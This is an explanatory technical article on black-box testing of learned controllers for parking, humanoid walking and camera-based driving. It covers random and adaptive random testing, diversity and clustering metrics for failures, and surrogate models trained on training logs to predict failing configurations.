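# Black-box testing of learned controllers with varied inputs and surrogate models that predict failure

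## What is tested, and what counts as a failure?

A learned controller is software that operates a machine and acquired its behaviour through training rather than from hand-written rules. Most are neural networks. A learned controller might park a car, keep a two-legged robot upright, or steer around a track using camera images. Black-box testing means running the controller from many different starting situations and recording where it fails, without looking inside the network. Runs take time and a well-trained controller seldom fails, so much of the research concerns how to choose the runs. Testers pick situations that differ from one another, and they train a surrogate, a quick-to-run model that predicts which situations will probably end in failure.

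Many of the experiments use the same three tasks: Parking, Humanoid and Driving. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) trained a controller for each task to evaluate their testing tool, Indago, and later groups have reused the tasks.

### The controller and its episodes

A controller, which most papers call an agent, works in small time steps. At step $t$ it receives an observation $o_t$, such as a camera image or a list of joint angles, and returns an action $a_t$, such as a steering angle and a throttle setting. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, written $\pi$, so that $a_t = \pi(o_t)$. After each action the simulator advances one step and returns a reward, a number that the designers chose to be high when the task is going well. An episode is one run of the controller from a starting situation until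 success, failure or a time limit.

Reinforcement learning trains the policy by trial and error. The early actions are more or less random. Over thousands of episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Developers usually vary the starting situation between episodes, since a controller trained on only one track can memorise it. Biagiola and Tonella stopped training each controller once it had succeeded in 100 consecutive episodes, which took 8,789 episodes for Parking.

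### Testing from the outside

A white-box tester works from the network's weights or the activity of its neurons. A black-box tester only chooses inputs and observes outputs, so the same procedure can test controllers with very different internal structures, whether they take in camera images or joint angles. However, a failing run shows where the controller fails but not what inside the network caused the failure. Indago uses one record from the controller's development, the log of its training episodes, but it takes only the starting situations and outcomes from that log and never reads the controller's weights.

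A test input for an image classifier can be a single image. A controller's result, however, depends on a long series of observations, and its own actions help determine the next observation, so the tester cannot fix the hundredth camera image in advance without taking over the steering. Instead, the tester fixes the configuration, which is the group of settings that define the episode before it begins, such as the start position and the obstacles. The controller and the simulator determine everything after that.

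Other research adds small disturbances to the raw sensor input until the controller goes wrong. Biagiola and Tonella distinguish their work from these adversarial attacks, which test whether corrupted input can mislead the controller. They vary the configuration and leave the sensor input unaltered, to test whether the controller can cope with a situation it might meet in ordinary use.

*The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) describes configurations as structured tables that mix continuous values, such as a position, with categories, such as the choice of a parking spot. Methods that compare images therefore need some adaptation before testers can use them on configurations.

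### Parking

The Parking task runs in the HighwayEnv driving simulator. A car starts somewhere in a parking area with 20 spots and has to end up in a particular one, facing the right way. The controller sets the throttle and steering, both of which are continuous. Biagiola and Tonella trained it with truncated quantile critics (TQC), an algorithm for continuous actions, combined with hindsight experience replay (HER), which learns from a missed goal by treating the place the car reached as if it had been the goal. Bartlett and colleagues name a different algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), but they reuse the models from the original study, so the original description takes precedence.

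A Parking configuration has four parts: the target spot, the car's heading, the set of occupied spots, and the car's position. Biagiola and Tonella give this example:

`[20, 0.0, {3, 5, 6, 8, 13}, (0.0, 0.0)]`

The target is spot 20, and other cars stand in spots 3, 5, 6, 8 and 13. The controller's car begins at the centre of the parking area with heading 0.0, on a scale where the interval from 0 to 1 covers a full rotation. To feed this to a surrogate, Biagiola and Tonella write the occupied spots as twenty zeros and ones, one for each spot. In the example, the third, fifth, sixth, eighth and thirteenth of these are ones and the rest are zeros. The configuration then becomes a row of 24 numbers: the target, the heading, the twenty zeros and ones, and the two coordinates of the position.

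At each step of an episode, the controller receives an observation and returns a throttle value and a steering value. The simulator then moves the car a little and returns a negative reward proportional to the remaining straight-line distance to spot 20. This repeats until the episode ends in one of three ways. If the car reaches spot 20 with the right heading, the controller receives a fixed bonus and passes the test. If the car hits a parked car, the controller receives a large penalty and fails. If time runs out first, the controller also fails, even if the car is close to the spot.

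In this layout spot 19 is empty, which leaves some room beside the target that a car in that spot would take away. Biagiola and Tonella illustrate two types of Parking failure. In one, the controller hits a car next to the target spot. In the other, it hits nothing but cannot bring the car into the spot at the right angle before the time limit.

Not every row of 24 numbers makes a fair test. A target spot that already holds a parked car would defeat any driver, so the validity rules forbid it. They also confine the target and the parked cars to the 20 spots, and they limit the car's starting position to between -10 and 10 on the x axis and between -5 and 5 on the y axis. The x limit keeps the car from starting too far away. The y limit keeps it from starting so close to the parked cars that no manoeuvre is possible. A valid test can still sit right at the edge of these limits: Bartlett and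 colleagues print a configuration with ten parked cars and a start at (1.83, -4.96), which is within 0.04 of the y limit. (Their example has a target spot numbered 0, so they seem to count the spots from 0 and not from 1.)

### Humanoid and Driving

In Humanoid, the controller has to make a simulated two-legged robot walk on a smooth surface in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The configuration describes the robot's initial state in 47 numbers: 24 for the positions and rotations of the joints and 23 for their velocities. At every step, the controller receives an observation of 376 numbers and sets 17 actuated joints in response. An episode lasts at most 300 steps. The robot fails if the height of its abdomen leaves the range from 1 to 2, which indicates a fall, and succeeds if it is still up when time runs out. In Parking, running out of time counts as a failure.

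The validity rule for Humanoid requires each of the 47 numbers to lie within 0.03 of its value in a standard starting pose. The third joint value, for example, is 1.4 in the standard pose and may range from 1.37 to 1.43. All valid tests therefore start from nearly the same posture, and whether the robot stays up can depend on differences an observer would hardly notice.

In the driving task, which some papers call SDC or DonkeyCar after its simulator, the controller receives a 160 by 120 pixel image from a camera at the front of a car and returns steering and throttle. The configuration is the shape of the track, written as 12 pairs of a command and a value. The commands S, L and R lay a straight piece, a left curve and a right curve, and their values give the length in road units. The command DY comes before each curve, and its value sets the angle by which each unit of the curve turns.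 For example, (S, 2), (DY, 15.2), (L, 3) describes two units of straight road followed by a three-unit left curve that turns 3 × 15.2 = 45.6 degrees. The controller fails if the car leaves the road and succeeds if the car crosses the end line.

The rules for tracks are stricter. A track must begin and end with a straight piece, each DY must precede a curve, the road may not cross itself, and no curve may turn by more than 170 degrees. Biagiola and Tonella add two requirements unrelated to solvability: a track must have at least three curves, including at least one of 120 degrees or more. These requirements exclude trivially easy tracks, so a failure rate on Driving applies to fairly demanding roads rather than roads in general.

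### When a run counts against the controller

In all three tasks, a test passes or fails according to the task's own criterion, not the reward. The Humanoid reward favours fast walking, but a robot that shuffles slowly for 300 steps still passes. So does a car that parks just before the time limit. Some surrogates learn from such near misses, but the simulator run that confirms a test returns only pass or fail.

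A failure is informative only if a better controller could have avoided it. The validity rules are meant to guarantee this, but developers wrote them from their knowledge of the task, and nobody has proved that every valid configuration has a solution. Biagiola and Tonella therefore took all the failing configurations that their methods had found and resumed training each controller on them. With some additional training, the controllers learned to complete every one. This is good evidence that those configurations are solvable, because a single successful run shows that a solution exists, even though the original controller had not learned it.

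The Humanoid and Driving simulators are not deterministic, so the same controller can pass a configuration in one run and fail it in another. Biagiola and Tonella ran each of these configurations ten times and counted a failure only if the controller failed in more than half of the runs. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, ran each generated test once. If the robot falls from a particular starting pose 30% of the time, the majority rule will usually count a pass, while a single run has a 30% chance of recording a failure. Failure counts from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable on Humanoid and Driving, even where the task is the same.

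### Why random testing is slow

The simplest way to test a controller is to draw valid configurations at random and run them. Biagiola and Tonella describe this as the standard practice. The time needed to find a failure depends on the base rate $p$, the share of randomly drawn configurations on which the controller fails.

A single run passes with probability $1-p$. If the draws are independent, $n$ runs all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of finding at least one failure is

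$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Let $m$ be the average number of runs needed to see the first failure. The tester always makes a first run. With probability $1-p$ it passes, and the tester then needs another $m$ runs on average. Hence $m = 1 + (1-p)m$, which gives $m = 1/p$.

Xu and colleagues provide a figure for Parking. They took configurations from the controller's training log, reran 4,547 of them with the final controller, and found a failure rate of 1.4%. The log itself had shown 2.6%, but its entries came from a controller that was still learning, and some of the outcomes had since changed. With $p = 0.014$ the first failure takes about 71 runs on average. The chance of having found at least one grows as follows:

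| Random runs | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 10 | 13% |
| 50 | 51% |
| 100 | 76% |
| 213 | 95% |

A single simulator run can last tens of seconds, according to Xu and colleagues. At 30 seconds each, 71 runs take about 36 minutes and 213 runs take an hour and three quarters. That is manageable for finding one failure, but a developer who wants a hundred failures to study would need around 7,100 runs, or some 60 hours on one machine, and many of those failures might be similar. Testing also takes longer as the controller improves, because halving $p$ doubles the average number of runs needed to find a failure. At a base rate of 0.1%, that average is 1,000 runs, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure takes nearly 3,000.

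Biagiola and Tonella also stress that when failures are slow to find, a tester who finds none may conclude that the controller is safe. At a failure rate of 1.4%, a batch of 50 random tests would contain no failures almost half the time. A block of 100 episodes, the same length as the failure-free streak that ended training in their study, would contain none about one time in four.

Both groups' random tests on Parking fit this arithmetic. At a failure rate of 1.4%, the expected number of failures is 0.7 in 50 runs and 1.4 in 100. Xu and colleagues found an average of 0.5 in 50 runs over ten repetitions, counting only failures that were not already in the log. Biagiola and Tonella found about one in 100 runs.

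In Driving, the controller failed on 12.8% of the logged tracks when Xu and colleagues reran them. At that rate, 50 random tests would find about six failures, but theirs found fewer than one. Their count leaves out failures already in the log, but this cannot account for much of the gap, since a random track will almost never match a logged one exactly. More likely, the log holds a harder mix of tracks than the random generator produces, though Xu and colleagues do not discuss the gap. So while 1.4% is a reasonable estimate of the base rate for Parking, 12.8% is probably too high for Driving. A tester who used it to plan a random search would expect the first failure after about eight runs, when the real wait is probably more than 50.

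## Why do varied inputs expose more faults, and how is variety measured?

Random testing is slow partly because it chooses each test independently of earlier ones. A controller that passes one test will probably pass similar configurations too, so a tester looking for failures should next try a configuration unlike those it has passed.

Spreading tests out in this way should help a tester find a failure sooner. Inputs that cause failures tend to lie close together, so tests that are far apart are more likely to land in a failing region. It should also make each failure more informative. A failure is a single run that goes wrong, while a fault is the weakness in the controller that causes it. Once one test has landed in a failing region, a second test there will probably fail because of the same fault, so the developer learns little from it.

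### Failing regions

The first argument comes from ordinary software. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020) reviewed 140 papers in *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* and report that researchers in several fields independently observed failing inputs forming connected regions. The survey describes a program's failures by their rate, which is the base rate of the previous section, and by their pattern, which is the shape and location of the failing inputs.

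Failing inputs usually form blocks, strips or points. Suppose a program takes a temperature and a humidity. If it fails whenever the temperature is between 30 and 31 degrees, whatever the humidity, the failing inputs form a strip. If it fails only when both values are within narrow ranges, they form a block. If it fails on isolated, unrelated pairs of values, they form points. Earlier studies found strips and blocks more often than points.

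There is less direct evidence for learned controllers. Moving the car's starting position in Parking by a centimetre will usually leave the outcome unchanged, which suggests that failing inputs form connected regions. On Driving, Xu and colleagues suspect that some roads in the training log lie inside dense failing regions, where small changes to the road lead to the same crash. They offer this as a possible explanation for one search's poor results, but did not map the regions.

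### Ten tests on a line

A simple example shows how much spreading out the tests can help. Suppose each test input is a number between 0 and 1, and the controller fails on an interval of width 0.1 whose position the tester does not know.

Suppose the tester places ten tests at 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95. Neighbouring tests are 0.1 apart, and the outermost tests are 0.05 from the ends, so a stretch of width 0.1 cannot fit between them. One of the ten tests always hits it. If the tester draws ten random numbers instead, each misses the stretch with probability 0.9, and the chance of at least one hit is

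$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65.$$

Spaced and random tests both average one failure in ten tests, because the stretch covers a tenth of the interval. But the number varies with random tests. Ten random tests find no failure 35% of the time, one failure 39% of the time, and two or more 26% of the time. When they find two or more, all the failures come from the same stretch, so by the second argument the extra ones are mostly wasted.

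This advantage depends on the failures lying together. Cut the failing stretch into $m$ equal pieces and scatter them at random. Each piece now has width $0.1/m$ and contains one of the spaced tests with probability of roughly $1/m$. The chance that at least one piece contains a test is then about

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^m.$$

The total failing width is still 0.1, so random tests do about as well as before:

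| Failing pieces | Width of each | Hit by ten spaced tests | Hit by ten random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

With ten pieces, testing a point 0.1 away from one that passed no longer has any advantage, because the pass gives no information about the result there.

Spacing also helps little when the failing stretch is in one piece but much narrower than the gaps between tests. If its width is 0.014, matching the 1.4% failure rate on Parking, ten spaced tests hit it with probability 0.14 and ten random tests with probability 0.13. With 71 tests, the spaced tests are almost certain to hit it, while the random tests hit it with probability 0.63.

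### Adaptive random testing

Nobody can lay an even grid over a real configuration space. Ten values for each of the 47 numbers in a Humanoid configuration would give $10^{47}$ tests. Chen and colleagues introduced a cheaper way to spread tests out in 2001, which they called adaptive random testing. Their original version works as follows:

1. Run one random test. If it passes, put it in a set $E$ of executed tests.
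2. Draw $k$ random candidates without running them.
3. For each candidate, compute the distance to every test in $E$ and keep the smallest of these distances.
4. Run the candidate whose smallest distance is largest.
5. If it passes, add it to $E$ and return to step 2. If it fails, stop.

In symbols, the method chooses from the candidate set $C$ the test

$$c^* = \arg\max_{c \in C} \; \min_{e \in E} \; \mathrm{dist}(c, e).$$

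For numerical inputs, the distance is usually Euclidean, the ordinary straight-line distance extended to any number of dimensions. Suppose the controller has passed tests at 0.2 and 0.9, and the new candidates are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.7. Their distances to the nearest executed test are 0.05, 0.3 and 0.2, so the tester runs 0.5. A variant called restricted random testing draws candidates one at a time until one falls outside an exclusion zone around the earlier tests, so the number of candidates varies.

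The usual measure of improvement is the number of tests needed to reach the first failure. Chen and colleagues applied the method to twelve numerical programs, for which Huang and colleagues list improvements over random testing of between 1% and 52%, with eight of the twelve above 40%. If a 42% reduction carried over to Parking, the average number of runs needed to reach the first failure would fall from 71 to about 41.

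Other studies found much smaller improvements. Walkinshaw and Fraser tried the method on eight units of code and found changes between -2% and 9%; five of the eight did slightly worse than under random testing. The survey also lists two systems that are closer to a learned controller than a numerical program is. A real-time embedded system improved by 3%, and a model of a drone's cruise control by between 5% and 43%.

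Many of the experiments also assume that failures cluster together, which is what makes spreading out work. Of the 131 papers with an empirical evaluation, 58 used only simulations, which place an artificial failing region in a square or cube and count the tests until one lands inside. Every paper that specified the shape of the failures used regular shapes such as squares and strips, and only two also tried irregular ones. All of these papers included simulations with a single failing region, the most favourable case in the table above.

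Most simulations also used very few dimensions. Nearly all included two-dimensional inputs, and at most four papers used any given number of dimensions above four. Parking and Humanoid configurations have far more, and distances between random points become more similar as the number of dimensions grows. Two random points between 0 and 1 are 0.33 apart on average, with a standard deviation of 0.24, so a few random candidates will often include one that is far from everything tested so far. If each of the 47 values in a Humanoid configuration is drawn uniformly from its permitted range, two random configurations are about 0.17 apart, with a standard deviation of only 0.015, so almost every pair is between 0.14 and 0.20 apart. The most distant candidate is then hardly more distant than the rest, and choosing it makes little difference.

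### The cost of computing distances

Arcuri and Briand (2011) challenged the method in *Adaptive random testing: an illusion of effectiveness?* They objected that computing the distances takes time, which a count of test runs leaves out. Their experiments covered nine numerical programs, according to Huang and colleagues.

The cost grows quickly. To choose test number $n$, the tester compares $k$ candidates with $n-1$ earlier tests. Over $n$ tests, this adds up to

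$$\frac{k\,n(n-1)}{2}$$

distances. With ten candidates each time, 1,000 tests need about 5 million distances and 100,000 tests need about 50 billion. Many numerical programs finish in a tiny fraction of a second, so random testing could run a great many extra tests in the time that adaptive random testing spends on choosing.

Timings from Ciupa and colleagues support the objection. They applied the method to eight faulty classes from an object-oriented library. It was more effective than random testing on all eight, by between 21% and 94%, but it reached the first failure sooner on only two. On one class, it was 21% more effective but took about eleven times as long.

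Researchers have responded by reducing the computation needed for the distance step. One method, forgetting, compares each candidate with only some of the earlier tests. *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023) instead uses approximate nearest-neighbour search, which finds an earlier test that is probably among the closest without checking all of them. These methods reduce the problem but do not always remove it. In a study of 17 object-oriented programs, adaptive random testing with forgetting ranged from faster than random testing to several times slower. Huang and colleagues conclude that adaptive random testing is usually more effective than random testing but can still be less efficient once computation time is counted.

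The objection is much weaker for learned controllers, because a simulator run takes far longer than a distance calculation. Choosing each of 10,000 Parking tests from ten candidates would require about 500 million distance calculations. At a million per second, these would take a little over eight minutes, while running the tests would take 83 hours at 30 seconds each. The shape of the failing regions and the number of dimensions raise more serious doubts.

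### Geometric diversity

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct test of whether more varied inputs reveal more faults in neural networks. The study used five image classifiers and four image datasets, showing handwritten digits, clothes, everyday objects and house numbers. The networks classified between 83% and 88% of the images correctly.

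Comparing images pixel by pixel reveals little about their content, so they passed each image through VGG-16, a network that other researchers had trained on over 14 million labelled photographs. The activations in one of its later layers are numbers, called features, that reflect such things as shapes and colours. They then rescaled each feature to run from 0 to 1 so that features with a large range would not dominate.

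Their best measure is geometric diversity. Put the features of each image in the set $S$ into one row of a matrix $V_S$. The geometric diversity is

$$G(S) = \det\left(V_S V_S^{T}\right),$$

which is the squared volume of the box-like shape whose edges are the rows. With two images and two features, the shape is a parallelogram. If the rows are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the parallelogram is a square of area 1 and $G = 1$. If the rows are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.9, 0.1)$, the two edges point in almost the same direction, the area is 0.1, and $G = 0.01$. Two identical images give a flat shape with $G = 0$, so the tester has to remove duplicates first. In practice, Aghababaeyan and colleagues use the logarithm of $G$, because the determinant itself can become too large for a computer to represent.

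They also tried the standard deviation of the features and explain why it can mislead. On a single feature, the values 0, 0, 1 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.50, while 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.37. The first set scores higher even though it contains only two different inputs. Another measure, normalised compression distance, estimates variety from how well a set of inputs compresses together, but it takes too long to compute on large sets.

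Aghababaeyan and colleagues then counted faults rather than failures, since a network often misclassifies many images for the same reason. They grouped the misclassified images by their features, the correct label and the network's wrong answer, and counted each group as one fault. For one of the digit-reading networks, 1,215 misclassified test images and 8,055 misclassified training images yielded 85 faults. The other pairings of network and image collection had between 137 and 187 faults.

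Geometric diversity correlated positively with the number of faults that a set of images revealed, but neuron coverage did not. Neuron coverage is a family of white-box measures of how much of a network's internal activity the inputs exercise, and it had been the more common guide for testing neural networks. In preliminary experiments, diversity did not correlate significantly with the share of images that a network misclassified. This fits the example on the line, where spreading the tests out made the failures less repetitive without changing their average number.

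Part of the correlation may come from the method, because Aghababaeyan and colleagues used VGG-16 features both to measure variety and to form the groups they counted as faults. A set of inputs that is spread out in those features will tend to reach more groups, whether or not the groups correspond to different weaknesses in the network.

Variety also does not measure difficulty, and a set of very different but easy images will reveal no faults. *DeepGD* (2023), later work by the same group, therefore searches for sets of images that have high geometric diversity and that the network is uncertain about. It found more faults than nine other selection methods.

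Bartlett and colleagues note that VGG-16 cannot process a controller's configuration, because the configuration is a table and not an image. The Driving controller does receive images, but the camera produces them only during a run, too late to help decide whether the run is worth making.

Geometric diversity is also always zero when a set contains more inputs than features, because some rows of the feature matrix must then be combinations of others, which makes the determinant zero. For images, Aghababaeyan and colleagues avoid this by taking features from a layer that has enough of them. A Parking or Driving configuration has only 24 numbers and a Humanoid one has 47, so geometric diversity computed directly on them would be zero for any set of 50 tests, however varied.

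### Distances between configurations

Testers of controllers therefore use simpler distances, which require every configuration to be a row of numbers of the same length. The choice of numbers has a large effect. Take the Parking example from the previous section, with target spot 20, heading 0.0 and a parked car in spot 13. Using the row of 24 numbers without any rescaling, a few changes have these Euclidean distances:

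| Change to the configuration | Distance |
|---|---|
| Target moves from spot 20 to spot 19 | 1 |
| Target moves from spot 20 to spot 1 | 19 |
| Parked car moves from spot 13 to spot 14 | 1.41 |
| Car starts facing the opposite way (heading 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Car starts at heading 0.99, almost the original direction | 0.99 |

Turning the car to face the opposite way might make parking much harder, but it counts for half as much as moving the target to the next number. The heading also wraps around, so 0.0 and 0.99 are nearly the same direction, even though the difference between the two values is almost the largest possible.

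One-hot encoding solves the problem with the target by replacing the spot number with twenty values, all zero except for a one at the chosen spot. Any two different targets are then $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ apart. This is right for a category, where the numbers are only names, but it discards the information that spots 19 and 20 are neighbours.

Some parts of a configuration, such as a list of parked cars, vary in length. Zero-padding makes the lists equal in length by adding zeros to the end of the shorter ones. Bartlett and colleagues use both techniques and then measure variety in two ways.

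Their first measure is the mean Euclidean distance from a new configuration $e$ to the set $S$ of configurations that the search has already selected:

$$D(e, S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \lVert e - s \rVert.$$

The mean has a weakness similar to that of the standard deviation. Suppose $S$ contains 0, 0.1 and 1 on the line, and the candidates are 0.55 and 1. Their mean distances to the tests in $S$ are 0.48 and 0.63, so the measure ranks an exact copy of an earlier test above a test in the middle of the largest gap. Adaptive random testing avoids this because it uses only the distance to the nearest earlier test, which is 0.45 for the first candidate and 0 for the second.

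Their second measure begins with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of describing data with fewer numbers. PCA finds the direction along which the configurations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Keeping only the first few directions shortens each configuration while preserving most of the variation. Bartlett and colleagues group the shortened configurations into clusters and score a new configuration by its distance to the nearest cluster centre. In the example on the line, the centres would be 0.05 and 1, so this measure selects the candidate in the gap at 0.55, which scores 0.45, over the copy, which scores 0.

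Both measures need only the configuration, so a search can compute them before any simulator run and use variety as one of its goals.

### Input diversity and output diversity

After the runs, testers also want to know how varied the failures are. Biagiola and Tonella measure this in two ways. Input diversity is how much the failing configurations differ from one another, and output diversity is how much the controller's behaviour differs between failing episodes. For example, if a car runs off at the first sharp bend on twenty very different tracks, input diversity is high and output diversity is low.

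Biagiola and Tonella describe behaviour by recording a trajectory, which is the car's position at each step for Parking and Driving, and the height of the robot's abdomen for Humanoid. For Driving, Xu and colleagues instead use the car's distance from the centre of the road, which shows how the car leaves the road, wherever on the track this happens.

Episodes have different lengths, so both groups pad the shorter trajectories with zeros, which can distort the comparison. For example, a Humanoid robot might fall after 70 steps in one episode and after 200 in another. Its height stays between 1 and 2 until it falls, so the two heights differ by at most 1 at each of the first 70 steps, which together contribute at most $\sqrt{70} \approx 8.4$ to the distance. Over the next 130 steps, one trajectory is all zeros and the other stays above 1, which contributes at least $\sqrt{130} \approx 11.4$.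 The time of the fall therefore outweighs any difference in how the robot moved before it.

### Clusters, coverage and entropy

To turn these distances into a score, Biagiola and Tonella pool the failures from all the methods they compare and cluster them with k-means. This algorithm starts with $k$ centres, assigns each failure to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its failures, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. They cluster the failures twice, once by configuration and once by trajectory.

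The tester must choose $k$. A common guide is the silhouette score. For one failure, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is

$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

and the score for the whole clustering is the average over all failures. A score close to 1 means that the clusters are compact and far apart. Biagiola and Tonella start from two clusters and accept a larger number only if it raises the best score so far by at least 20%, so that random fluctuations do not create new clusters. Bartlett and colleagues follow the same rule. It favours small numbers of clusters, sometimes strongly. If two clusters score 0.84, a larger number would need a score of at least 1.008, which is impossible because the maximum is 1.

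With the clusters fixed, there are two scores for each testing method. Coverage is the share of clusters in which the method found at least one failure. Entropy measures how evenly its failures are spread over the clusters. If $\eta_i$ is the share of the method's failures that lie in cluster $i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \log_2 \eta_i,$$

where an empty cluster contributes zero. Dividing by the largest possible value, $\log_2 k$, gives the normalised entropy, which runs from 0, when all the failures lie in one cluster, to 1, when every cluster holds the same number.

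Suppose that a method finds ten failures and that they fall 8, 1, 1 and 0 over four clusters. Three of the four clusters contain a failure, so coverage is 75%. The shares are 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, which gives

$$H = 0.258 + 0.332 + 0.332 = 0.922,$$

and dividing by $\log_2 4 = 2$ gives 0.46. Biagiola and Tonella print the formula without its minus sign, which would make the result -0.46. This must be a misprint, since they describe the normalised entropy as lying between 0 and 1 and report only values in that range.

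Other ways of splitting the failures give these scores:

| Failures in the four clusters | Coverage | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 25% | 0 |
| 8, 1, 1, 0 | 75% | 0.46 |
| 4, 3, 3, 0 | 75% | 0.79 |
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 100% | 0.99 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 50% | 0.50 |

The last row shows why entropy can mislead when read alone. A method with only two failures has higher entropy than one with ten failures in three clusters, because its two failures are in different places.

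In the Driving results of Biagiola and Tonella, the input and output diversity of a search's failures could differ greatly. One genetic search, which creates new configurations by combining and altering earlier ones, found 42 failing tracks on average. The tracks were varied, with an input entropy of 98%, but most of the crashes were alike, with an output entropy of only 13%. Another search, which improves a single configuration step by step, found only 11 failures, but their input entropy was 84% and their output entropy was 87%. A tester who looked only at the configurations would prefer the first search for both the number and the variety of its failures.

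### How the number of clusters changes the verdict

All these scores depend on $k$. In a hypothetical test of the Parking controller, method A finds four failures in which the car hits the vehicle beside the target spot, each at a slightly different angle. Method B finds one of these collisions and one timeout, in which the car is not in the spot when the time limit passes. We represent the failures as points on a line, with the collisions at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the timeout at 1. Method B's collision is the one at 0.

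With two clusters, k-means puts all the collisions together and the timeout by itself, so method A covers one cluster and method B covers both. With five clusters, each position is its own cluster, so A covers four and B covers two. Either result can be right, depending on whether four similar collisions should count as one kind of failure or as four.

The published Parking results show how coarse the clusters can be. Biagiola and Tonella compared their searches with a method that draws many random configurations and runs the one with the highest failure score. This method found 13 failures on average, with an input coverage of exactly 50% and an input entropy of zero. Zero entropy means that all its failures in each repetition fell into a single cluster, so 50% coverage means there were only two clusters in total. One of their own searches also found 13 failures but had 100% coverage, which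 means it reached just one more cluster.

Xu and colleagues, who developed the DreamTest surrogate, argue that reporting results for a single value of $k$ can bias a comparison for this reason. They cluster the failure trajectories separately for every $k$ from 2 to 40. They use the same clusters for all the methods and count how many each method reaches, averaged over ten repetitions. Readers can then see whether one method leads across the whole range or only at a convenient value of $k$.

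When configurations were selected simply by taking each surrogate's highest-scoring ones from a large random pool, several older surrogates reached more clusters than DreamTest on Driving at small values of $k$, but DreamTest reached more at larger values. Under the same procedure, DreamTest led on Parking and Humanoid across almost the whole range of $k$. A comparison at a single value of $k$ could therefore have favored either DreamTest or an older surrogate on Driving, but the choice of $k$ would have made little difference on the other two tasks.

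Even when $k$ is swept, the number of failures a method finds affects how many clusters it reaches. A method that finds seven failures can reach at most seven clusters, and as $k$ grows, more failures end up in clusters of their own. At the largest values of $k$, the cluster count is therefore close to the failure count, and a method can lead just by finding more failures. Comparing equal numbers of failures from each method would separate the effect of variety from the effect of the number of failures.

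## How does a cheap model learn to predict failure?

A surrogate estimates how difficult each configuration is, which spreading tests out does not show. It uses a function $f$ that takes a configuration $x$ and returns a failure score between 0 and 1. The surrogates in this section use no other information about the test. They learn from examples that each pair a configuration with the outcome of an episode. The main obstacle is that a good controller produces very few examples of failure.

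### Learning from weaker versions of the controller

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, faced an extreme case of this problem when testing controllers that keep a simulated humanoid standing and controllers that drive a car in TORCS, a racing simulator. These tasks are similar but not identical to Humanoid and Driving. After roughly 300,000 training episodes, a typical humanoid controller fell in about one of every 110,000 episodes. Collecting 100 failures from the finished controller would take about 11 million episodes.

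The controller had failed far more often while it was still learning. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained their surrogate on episodes from the controller's training, which the developers had already run. Each example consists of the starting situation $x$, a description $\theta$ of the controller at that moment, and the outcome $c$, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The surrogate estimates

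$$P(c = 1 \mid x, \theta).$$

In the simplest version, $\theta$ is the fraction of training completed. For the humanoid, it also includes the amount of random noise the training algorithm added to the actions to make the controller explore. The tester evaluates the finished controller by setting $\theta$ to its value at the end of training and varying $x$.

A simplified case explains why this can work. Suppose the probability of failure is a product,

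$$f(x, \theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta),$$

where $g$ describes how hard the situation is and $h$ how weak the controller is. If $h$ is 100 times larger for an early version than for the final one, the same number of episodes contains 100 times as many failures from which to learn $g$. The surrogate may still estimate $h$ badly for the final version, but this does not affect the search for failures. Changing $h$ multiplies every configuration's score by the same number, so the ranking stays the same.

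Real controllers do not follow this formula exactly, and the method depends on weaker versions failing in ways related to how the final one fails. Suppose an early parking controller often hits neighbouring cars, while the final one avoids them but runs out of time when it starts facing away from the target. A surrogate trained on the early collisions would select the wrong configurations to test.

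The assumption held up well on both of Uesato and colleagues' tasks. They repeatedly drew a large batch of random starting situations and ran only the one with the highest score from the surrogate. Finding a humanoid failure took a median of 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. On the driving task it took 5, compared with about 1,000. Replaying the situations that had failed during humanoid training took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, so the surrogate had learned more than a list of past failures.

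Biagiola and Tonella replayed configurations that had failed during training, leaving out the earliest ones, and counted how often the finished controller still failed. On average, replay found 31 failures on Parking and 13 on Driving, compared with about one for random testing. On Humanoid, it found one failure, no more than random testing did. Failures during training were therefore a good predictor of the finished controller's failures on two of the three tasks.

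### Indago's classifier

Indago trains its surrogate on the same kind of log but uses less of it. Each example is a pair $(e_i, c_i)$, where $e_i$ is the configuration of training episode $i$ and $c_i$ records whether the controller failed. The examples don't include $\theta$, so the surrogate cannot distinguish an episode run by a controller early in training from one run by a nearly finished controller.

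Biagiola and Tonella compensate by dropping the earliest episodes from the log, when the controller acts almost at random and often fails whatever the configuration. Dropping more episodes makes the remaining outcomes more relevant to the finished controller but leaves fewer failures to learn from. Some misleading examples still remain, because the controller tries random actions throughout training and these sometimes make it fail.

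The surrogate is a multi-layer perceptron, a basic type of neural network. For Parking, the 24 numbers of the configuration go into a layer of 32 units. Each unit multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds up the results and applies a nonlinear function. The outputs go into the next layer. The last layer produces two numbers, which the softmax function turns into probabilities of passing and failing that add up to 1. The probability of failing is the failure score.

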